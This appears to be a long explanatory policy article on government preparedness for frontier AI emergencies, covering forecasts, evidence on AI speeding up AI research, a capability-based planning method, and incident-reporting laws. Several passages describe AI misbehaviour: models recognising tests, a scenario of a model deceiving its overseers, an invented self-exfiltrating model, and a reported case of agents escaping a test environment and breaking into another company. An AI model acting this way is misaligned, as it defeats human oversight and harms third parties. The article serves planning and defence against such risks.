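# How governments can prepare for advanced AI built quickly by private companies

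## Why private development of advanced AI calls for government plans

Government preparedness for advanced AI means having the information, authority, people, plans and practice needed to handle an AI emergency in place before one begins. It became a separate subject because a few private companies build the most capable systems and learn what a new system can do before any government does. Most governments have procedures for a cyberattack on the power grid or an accident at a nuclear plant. The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials on AI emergencies, finds almost no such procedures for AI. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

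### What the terms mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including models that a company has not released. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, answering a medical question or drawing a picture.

One definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but there are many others. OpenAI defines it as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which arguably includes physical work such as plumbing, while Google DeepMind prefers to describe levels of AGI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the definitions into four milestones: AI that equals people at AI research, at the desk-bound parts of science, at all cognitive work, and at all work including physical work. AI could reach these milestones years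 apart. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore cause disputes over whether it had arrived, so planners do better to name narrower abilities that can be tested.

Superintelligence is a loose term for AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.) People who hold "short timelines" think that AI able to do most intellectual work, or to automate AI research, will arrive within a few years. *What's the short timeline plan?*, by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that even people who expect slower progress should put the chance of short timelines above 10%, and that this is enough to require a plan.

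In December 2026 the best models work as agents that can plan, use software tools and pursue a goal with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, estimated that agents could reliably complete jobs of about half an hour, using a stricter standard of success. Models also do a growing share of AI research itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an open-ended safety research problem on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time (five to seven days). Other models can design working viral genomes, and they beat human virologists at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.

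### How AI differs from the atomic bomb and Apollo

American politicians have more than once proposed treating AI as the United States treated the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. An article in Lawfare responded that the broader Apollo programme was a better model. Neither project exists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reckons that a real "Manhattan Project for AI" would be started by the US government, pool private computing resources, and spend a similar share of the economy to the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at their peak.

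The US government ran both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The Army Corps of Engineers managed the bomb project from 1942 and built its laboratory and fuel plants. NASA, a federal agency, managed the Moon landings. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts their costs at $22 billion and $98 billion in 2008 dollars, with annual spending on each peaking at 0.4% of US gross domestic product. Stine also stresses that each program had a concrete goal and that the government was the main user of what it was paying for.

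Most of the money for AI is private, and companies sell it to everyone. Investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into it since 2013, according to a Reuters count reported by TechRadar. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of firms, with the government "playing catch-up". Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

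Building AI models and owning the computers they run on are separate businesses, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* attributes virtually all of the computing capacity behind OpenAI and Anthropic to their cloud partners. An official who wants to halt a particular workload may therefore have to deal with both the developer and the owner of the data centre. The leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, although Epoch AI expects that their share could grow substantially.

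State ownership of the bomb project did not ensure that the whole government knew about it. Stine recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites, and that the congressional leaders who funded it knew almost nothing about it. But the president could ask the general in charge, and no president or prime minister has that relationship with an AI company.

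### Information, authority and pace

Three gaps follow from this arrangement, and a plan has to narrow all of them.

The most obvious problem is that companies know more about their AI systems than governments do. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays inside the company, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything the public can use, so officials who study only released products will miss the most advanced capabilities. US companies share some information voluntarily, but CNAS expects those arrangements to fall short as the firms have more to lose by being open.

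Even with full access, a government would learn only what the company knows, which may be less than one would hope. Models can increasingly tell tests from real use, which makes safety test results harder to trust. A company's ability to assess its own models can also change. In August 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models had become too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its own scheme, in one model. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, but one need not share its views to accept that governments would depend on what companies know.

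The authority gap arises when officials know what a model can do but lack the power to respond, for example by ordering a data centre to stop a workload. The Future Society observes that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are, what is running on them, or whether companies are keeping their safety promises. A government in that position might learn of a danger and then spend days working out whether it has the legal authority to act.

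The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Even rules that pass can become outdated. Some existing rules use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra safety measures. Developers have since found that they can also improve performance by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. The gap between AI progress and lawmaking would widen if AI took over most AI research. In IFP's most worrying scenario, advances as large as the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos would arrive every week or every day.

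None of this shows that governments should regulate heavily now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Planning partly resolves this because a government can choose a measure and check that it could carry it out, then hold off on imposing it until an agreed sign appears. Planning also has risks, and IFP, which favours preparation, warns against setting up a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

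The companies are reportedly preparing too (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). That is welcome but covers only part of the problem. A company can switch off its own model, but it cannot call up hospital staff or order a competitor to switch off theirs.

### The dangers a plan might cover

Misuse means using a model to do harm. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. There is less evidence about biological weapons, but the possible harm is greater. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

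Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that 2025 AI systems could not cause loss of control, but later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

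Power could become concentrated without any accident or attack. If a company automated its research, the models it keeps for itself might get so far ahead of those it sells that it gained a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion. IFP calls this risk speculative but plausible. Negele and colleagues describe a similar division between countries, into "AGI-makers and AGI-takers", in which the makers decide who gets access and on what terms.

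AI would cause an economic shock if it replaced workers faster than they or the tax system could adjust. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. Studies in Denmark and the United States have found no change in overall employment so far, but others have found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Negele and colleagues cite economists' forecasts ranging from a total GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years to growth of well over 10% every year.

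### From prevention to recovery

These dangers can unfold in hours, like a cyberattack, or over years, like a fall in employment, so the same ministry with the same instructions could hardly handle both. But emergency managers think about very different disasters in the same four phases, and those phases also apply to AI.

Prevention and preparation come first, and cover everything a government does before something goes wrong. Much of this is dull work on security, stocks and legal drafting, but some of it can't be made up for later. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If someone steals the weights of a powerful system, the government may lose much of its ability to respond, because anyone with a copy can run the system elsewhere.

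In the warning phase, officials learn that something is happening. For AI, the signal might come from a test result, a company's incident report or a worried employee. Response means trying to contain the harm by stopping the system, fixing the weakness it exploited and telling the public. Recovery means restoring what broke and investigating what went wrong. The findings then inform preparation, which makes the phases a cycle. CNAS recommends a standing mechanism for such reviews.

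### What a plan contains

Wasil and colleagues borrow their method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials must also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. They write a plausible story and ask at each step what the government could detect and do. In one story, a company's previous model made its AI research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find unknown flaws in the software that contains it. The managers fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them if they hold back, so they put the model to work on more AI research. Some employees want to warn the government but do not know whom to contact.

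A plan for that case would have six parts. The right-hand column gives illustrations of what each might hold.

| Part | What officials settle beforehand | In this story |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which emergencies to prepare for | A company automates its research and loses control of the result |
| Thresholds | Which observable level or event starts which action | A tenfold speed-up, or a test in which the model deceives its overseers |
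| Lead body | Which office coordinates the response | One office takes the employees' call and briefs the head of government |
| Powers | What the law allows that office to order | The developer, or the data centre's owner, must stop the workload |
| Resources | Staff, money and equipment | Specialists who can interpret the test results the same night |
| Rehearsals | Who practises, and how often | Officials and both companies talk through the first day |

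The parts depend on each other. An office that takes the call but has no power to stop the workload can only ask the company to stop it. If the office has that power but no specialists, it has to rely on what the company tells it when deciding whether to use it.

Weaknesses like these tend to stay hidden until people try to carry out the plan, which is why governments rehearse. They usually do so through tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. RAND, a research institute with long experience of war games, has run a series called "Day After AGI". After the exercises on a biological threat, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) listed abilities the US government should have, including monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and detecting outbreaks earlier, together with playbooks for using those abilities.

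## Choosing what to plan for when forecasts disagree

A government doesn't have the resources to prepare for every AI emergency, so it has to choose which ones to plan for. Expert forecasts of what is coming and how soon are of limited help in choosing, because experts disagree enormously and most of them have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### How the forecasts have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone would have done pretty well by assuming that what the company heads predicted for the next six months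 would take six to 18 months.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
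| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' largest error was on mathematics, where their forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

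Todd is not a neutral scorer, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score. Other tallies show more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a survey's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also fairly close on simple computer tasks and on fixing software bugs. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test that may matter more to planners than the other tests. They expected 62%, and AI reached 82%.

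Not everything moved faster than people expected. Most forecasters correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, has been one of the more accurate forecasts but was still a little too fast, as events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. So a planner cannot correct for past errors by bringing every date forward.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly, sometimes within weeks, and most government plans have to last longer than that. In mid-January, one forecaster predicted how long a software task AI would be able to handle that year, and by early March the prediction already looked clearly too conservative (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence).

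Averaging expert forecasts is of limited help because the experts don't cluster around a middle view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, much as earlier technologies did, and explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their outlook and that of *AI 2027*. Todd attributes some of his forecasting errors to choosing a midpoint. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued.

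All these track records are also limited because they mostly concern test scores and revenue, while planners want to know how likely a model is to help somebody make a pathogen or to escape from its developer. Nobody has a long record of forecasting such events, and a good record of forecasting FrontierMath scores is weak evidence of being able to do so.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

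The most important dispute for planning is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. If this has begun in earnest, even projections from recent trends may underestimate how fast AI will advance. The companies have the best evidence, but Google DeepMind has described its own evidence in two rather different ways within two months.

In October 2026 the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. The report's figures, as relayed in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), could support either side. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in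 April to 91% in September. But around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had just released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

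Both statements can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up a quarter of a research project and that AI doubles its speed. The whole project then takes 12.5% less time. An engineer might well call the faster coding a major help, while someone measuring the whole project might call the gain insignificant, because training runs and deciding what to try next take as long as before. A company also has a reason to play acceleration down in a document about risk and to play it up in a newspaper interview, especially when its parent plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year.

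Evidence from Anthropic points to a faster pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Across that range, progress that would have taken three years at the old pace would take between just over a year and almost 33 months.

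Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

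Commentators have read the same findings in opposite ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more suspicious, noting that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to sell shares to the public.

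Better measurements may not end the disagreement soon. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that the existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how much research companies have automated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to this research are also getting harder to measure. A government that waits for agreement about the pace of progress may therefore get it too late to use in planning.

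### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

Governments usually decide what to prepare for by ranking risks. Officials estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, combine the two, and give most attention to the risks that rank highest. This is sensible for river floods, because decades of records allow a decent estimate of their likelihood.

How an AI risk ranks depends on which expert officials ask. Suppose an AI accident would kill 100,000 people. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year, for an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Another puts it at 1 in 100,000, for an expected toll of one. A flood with a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing 400 people has an expected toll of 20. The accident ranks far above the flood on the first estimate and far below it on the second, and officials don't learn from either estimate what they would need to do about the accident.

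The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, on which the government bases its public National Risk Register, can miss dangers from advanced AI. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object that officials leave out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk they judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. (The main sources for these cut-offs date from 2018 and 2021, so the details may have changed.) Some forecasts put the danger from advanced AI well above the probability cut-off, but the two-year limit can still exclude it. A disaster with no chance of happening for three years and a 5% chance of happening in the fourth would be left out, even though a law to deal with it could easily take three years.

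The public register lists AI as a "chronic" risk, a category for medium and long-term challenges, but emergency planners work mainly from acute risks, each of which comes with a scenario of a particular event. When a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to adding it. In his written answer, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he pointed instead to a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

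The UK government does consider sudden dangers from AI. In DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another written answer, a minister mentioned preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) describes a government paper from July that puts AI near the centre of national resilience, largely because AI has made cyberattacks faster and bigger. In October 2025, the head of MI5 raised the possibility of AI systems evading human control. But a House of Lords Library briefing on that warning describes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents, all of which a risk ranking needs to estimate.

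### Influenza plans and COVID-19

A government can rank risks well and still make the wrong preparations. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A respiratory pandemic did come in 2020, but it was caused by a coronavirus that people without symptoms could spread. A plan that relies on people with symptoms staying at home misses these carriers. Mengesha and colleagues write that the UK's preparations had failed to anticipate such spread and that the response was ineffective as a result.

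The forecasters named roughly the right disaster years ahead, but the planners prepared for one version of it. The ability to test huge numbers of people quickly, for example, would have been useful against influenza, COVID-19 and many other infections, so its value did not depend on guessing the virus. The Royal Academy of Engineering later reviewed the government's method and recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying closer attention to how risks depend on each other.

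### Planning around what a government must be able to do

Decision making under deep uncertainty is the study of how to make choices when experts cannot agree on the odds. Researchers in this field look for choices that turn out acceptably in many futures, whereas conventional planners look for the best choice in the most likely one. The researchers also agree in advance on signs that should make them revise the plan. US defence planners, bank supervisors and the Dutch authorities that manage flooding have all used versions of the approach.

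In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues adapted this method to AI emergencies. Their five-person project is small and did not produce a finished tool, but they describe the steps in enough detail for a government to copy.

The team started by choosing four classes of threat and, for each class, three axes along which scenarios can differ. Each axis has two values, which gives eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

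| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many people have the AI; the harm is tangible or intangible; recursive self-improvement has happened or has not |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does; the actor has authority to use the AI this way or does not; the AI acts alone or a person approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; authorised or unauthorised; few or many people have the AI |
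| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended; few or many people have the AI; the AI acts alone or a person approves |

The team doesn't consider likelihood when selecting scenarios. If several fit one combination, it prefers the more severe ones. The grid is meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time, as happened in the United States, where 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios concerned terrorism. Four complete classes would hold 32 scenarios, and the team's library has just under 30.

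The team then lists 65 state capabilities, which are things a government can do, and writes each one as a function and a target. For instance, "contain × compute" means cutting off the computers that a dangerous system uses, and "contain × deployment" means halting the service through which people use it.

The raters then consider each state capability in each scenario. They begin with three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

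- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this? If not, they leave the rest blank.
- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government do it in time without specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

After that they give two scores, each from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) are the harms of the measure itself, ranging from the use of money and staff time to severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years after the measure ends. It is important to score these separately because a measure can work very well and still do severe harm.

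Timing affects these ratings a good deal. The raters step through each scenario moment by moment until the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. They judge effectiveness, necessity and externalities at that moment. They judge deployability later, at the last moment before delay would make the result worse, to give an unprepared government a fair chance to improvise.

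Only at the end does anyone apply a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a state capability helps without backfiring:

No-regret score = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

The score is the number of scenarios (s) in which the state capability applies and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. The formula excludes deployability. A high score means the capability is worth having, and the deployability rating shows whether the government must build it beforehand.

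### An invented example

Suppose that an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems to rented cloud computers. A government considers three state capabilities and gives them these invented ratings:

| State capability | A | D | N | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead body to coordinate the response | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Order cloud companies to cut off the computers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
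| Order a company to suspend public access to a model | No | – | – | – | – |

An existing crisis committee could meet the same evening to decide which agency acts, but that alone would not stop anything. Cutting off the computers could end the crisis, with some disruption to other customers who share them. Officials would need clear legal power to do this and a way to find the right machines, which they could hardly arrange overnight. Suspending public access would not help because the public never had access.

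In two more scenarios, people misuse AI models. In one, criminals attack hospitals with a model that a company sells as an online service. In the other, a group designs a pathogen with a model that anyone can download, and people start falling ill.

| State capability | Escaped model | Attack on hospitals | Pathogen | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilise a lead body | E 2, X 1: counts | E 2, X 1: counts | E 2, X 1: counts | 3 |
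| Cut off the computers | E 3, X 2: counts | E 2, X 3: does not count | Not applicable | 1 |
| Suspend public access | Not applicable | E 3, X 2: counts | E 1, X 1: does not count | 1 |

Cutting off the computers fails the test in the hospital attack because those machines also run services the hospitals need. Suspending access achieves little against the pathogen because people already have copies of the model.

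The lead body ranks first under the no-regret rule. A government that wants only measures that would change the course of a crisis would instead count scenarios with E = 3 and X ≤ 2. The lead body's score would then drop to zero, while the other two measures would keep their score of 1. The government can switch rules without redoing any ratings.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of their 65 state capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding, with up to 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable in a single scenario. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing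 institutions could meet some of the requirements.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception, which seems to resemble the invented example, came when the team counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployment in 32%. The team finds it promising that the order otherwise changed little. If larger studies confirm this stability, a government could start work before settling how likely a crisis is or how much risk to accept.

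The ranking may also partly reflect how broadly the team worded each item. Almost any emergency needs coordination, so an item as broad as mobilising institutions will score in nearly every scenario, whatever is true of AI. Containing deployment is much narrower, so it has fewer chances to score.

The no-regret ranking is also in tension with the result for loss of control. If a response needs 12 state capabilities and fails when any one is missing, a government that acquires only the top few gains some protection against many crises but perhaps none against the worst. The paper acknowledges that a government with a partial set "may effectively hold nothing". It still recommends beginning with coordination because this takes few resources. A government would choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators already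 exist. The worst scenarios also require the ability to contain computers, models, deployment and infrastructure.

Mengesha and colleagues say that their specific ranking is tentative, and they list many limits. A full exercise with 65 state capabilities and 28 scenarios would require busy experts to rate 1,820 pairs several times each. Where no state has ever acted, a rating for effectiveness is an informed guess. Another team would also choose different axes and find different scenarios.

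Even without likelihoods, the method favors whichever kind of scenario is most common in the library, because it counts every scenario equally. A government could correct this by weighting the scenarios by likelihood, but then it would need the forecasts it was trying to do without. The ratings also rank a government's needs by importance without showing how much to spend, what a particular government already has, or when to act. If-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated threshold is reached, are meant to settle when to act.

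### What UK planners already have

The UK government already does parts of this work. In June 2026 its Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". A set of scenarios is a better starting point than a single forecast, but Mengesha and colleagues object that the report explores these worlds without focusing on what the government would need to be able to do in them.

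The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment starts with response capabilities rather than forecasts. The Cabinet Office led a review of all 23 of the UK's capabilities, and for the first time a red team, whose job is to look for weaknesses, challenged the results. The assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios to test those capabilities against.

| Exercise | Officials start from | They get | For AI they still need |
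|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Risk Assessment | The likelihood and impact of each risk | A ranking | Cover for distant and very uncertain risks |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Five possible worlds | A description of each | A list of required state capabilities |
| National Capabilities Assessment | 23 response capabilities | A test of readiness | A set of AI scenarios |
| Method of Mengesha and colleagues | Scenarios in four threat classes | An order of priority | Ratings for the other 52 state capabilities, and an audit of what the UK has |

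The exercises could complement each other. The researchers compared their library with the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. A minister who doubts that AI will take off therefore cannot dismiss the whole list. However, most of the scenarios could not occur in Slow Burn, and the library as a whole leans towards Take-off.

Because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only current UK route to preparing for a sudden AI emergency. They could not identify any body responsible for working out which capabilities the state would need across departments. This work will also have to be repeated as threats change. The United States drew up a list of target capabilities from its 15 scenarios in the 2000s, and those scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.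 AI scenarios would probably go out of date faster, and officials can only update them if they know what the companies have built.

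## Learning what the companies have built

A company's staff may use a new model for months before the company announces it. Officials who first hear of the model from the announcement have missed the period when it was easiest to act. Officials need several kinds of information, most of it early.

| What officials need to know | By when | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans, including where the company will train and with how much computing power | Before a large training run begins | Check that the data centre is secure and have specialists ready |
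| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Before the company's own staff start using the model | Ask for safeguards while few people have access |
| Security breaches, above all the theft of model weights | Within hours | Trace the thief and warn likely targets |
| Incidents, such as an agent leaving its test environment | Within hours or days | Contain the harm and alert other companies |
| How far AI speeds up the company's research | Every few months | Judge how soon their plans will be out of date |

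Testing a model just before its public release would miss much of this. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the danger comes from a system that the company uses for its own research, and they argue that the best time to intervene is before that research speeds up sharply. Thieves can also steal a model before it goes on sale, and agents can break out during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A company might even decide never to sell its best research model, in which case a pre-release test would never happen.

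METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows a working alternative to testing at release. Companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies are releasing. However, each company decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the published report, so a government reading it learned less than METR did.

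### Seven ways to find out

Wasil and colleagues set out most of the options in 2024, borrowing some from nuclear safety and aviation. The last column of the table below shows what has happened to each option.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Who can withhold it | How it fails | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by government institutes | What a model can do | The company, by sharing the model late or not at all | Testers have too little time, or the model recognises the test | Exists in the US and UK, by agreement with companies |
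| Mandatory incident reports | Events that fit the legal definition | The company, by reading the definition narrowly | The report comes after the event, and near misses may not count | In force in California and the EU; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Outside auditors and evaluators | Whether safeguards work as the company claims | The company, through the scope of the work and redactions | The auditor relies on the company's goodwill | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI; promised by four more companies |
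| Resident government inspectors | Daily decisions and problems that nobody has written up | Staff and managers, with some difficulty | Inspectors lack expertise or grow too close to the company | No known case at an AI company |
| Regular staff interviews | Early impressions of a model, and private worries | Employees, or managers who coach them | Employees fear for their jobs | METR does some; no known government programme |
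| Whistleblower hotlines | What managers would rather hide | Nobody, once an employee decides to call | Nobody calls, or whoever answers doesn't understand | Partial legal protection in California and the EU |
| Intelligence and public sources | Chip purchases, building work and foreign plots to steal weights | Nobody directly | It reveals little about what a model can do | Exists, mostly for foreign threats |

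The United States has lost one source of information that it had when Wasil and colleagues were writing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even under the order, a company that noticed a dangerous ability during training, without running a formal safety test, did not have to tell anyone.

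Information can also reach the government without reaching anyone who can act on it. Wasil and colleagues use the term "escalation" for passing it to the right people. Suppose a junior official hears that a new model has made a company's research ten times faster. The official may not know whom to tell, or may tell a superior who sees good news for the economy but no security problem. Every channel in the table needs someone in government who can recognise a warning and knows where to send it.

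### Testing by invitation

For several years, companies have let outsiders test unfinished models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions since the launch of GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported working with the US and UK government institutes and giving outside assessors early versions and final candidates of its o3 model.

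METR had early access to o3 but was concerned that it had to evaluate o3 and a sister model in a hurry, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the model would have scored higher with more effort. Officials should therefore treat the results of a rushed test as the minimum a model can do, since it may be capable of a good deal more. METR added that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

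Companies can also decline to take part, which leaves outsiders with little to study. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models that METR carried out in partnership with the developers. The only models on the list that METR assessed without company involvement came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights for anyone to download. Outsiders cannot download an unreleased model that a company keeps on its own servers.

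### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require some reports. The EU law contains two separate duties, which people often confuse.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
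| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025; fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
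| EU AI Act, Article 73 (see below) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each member state |

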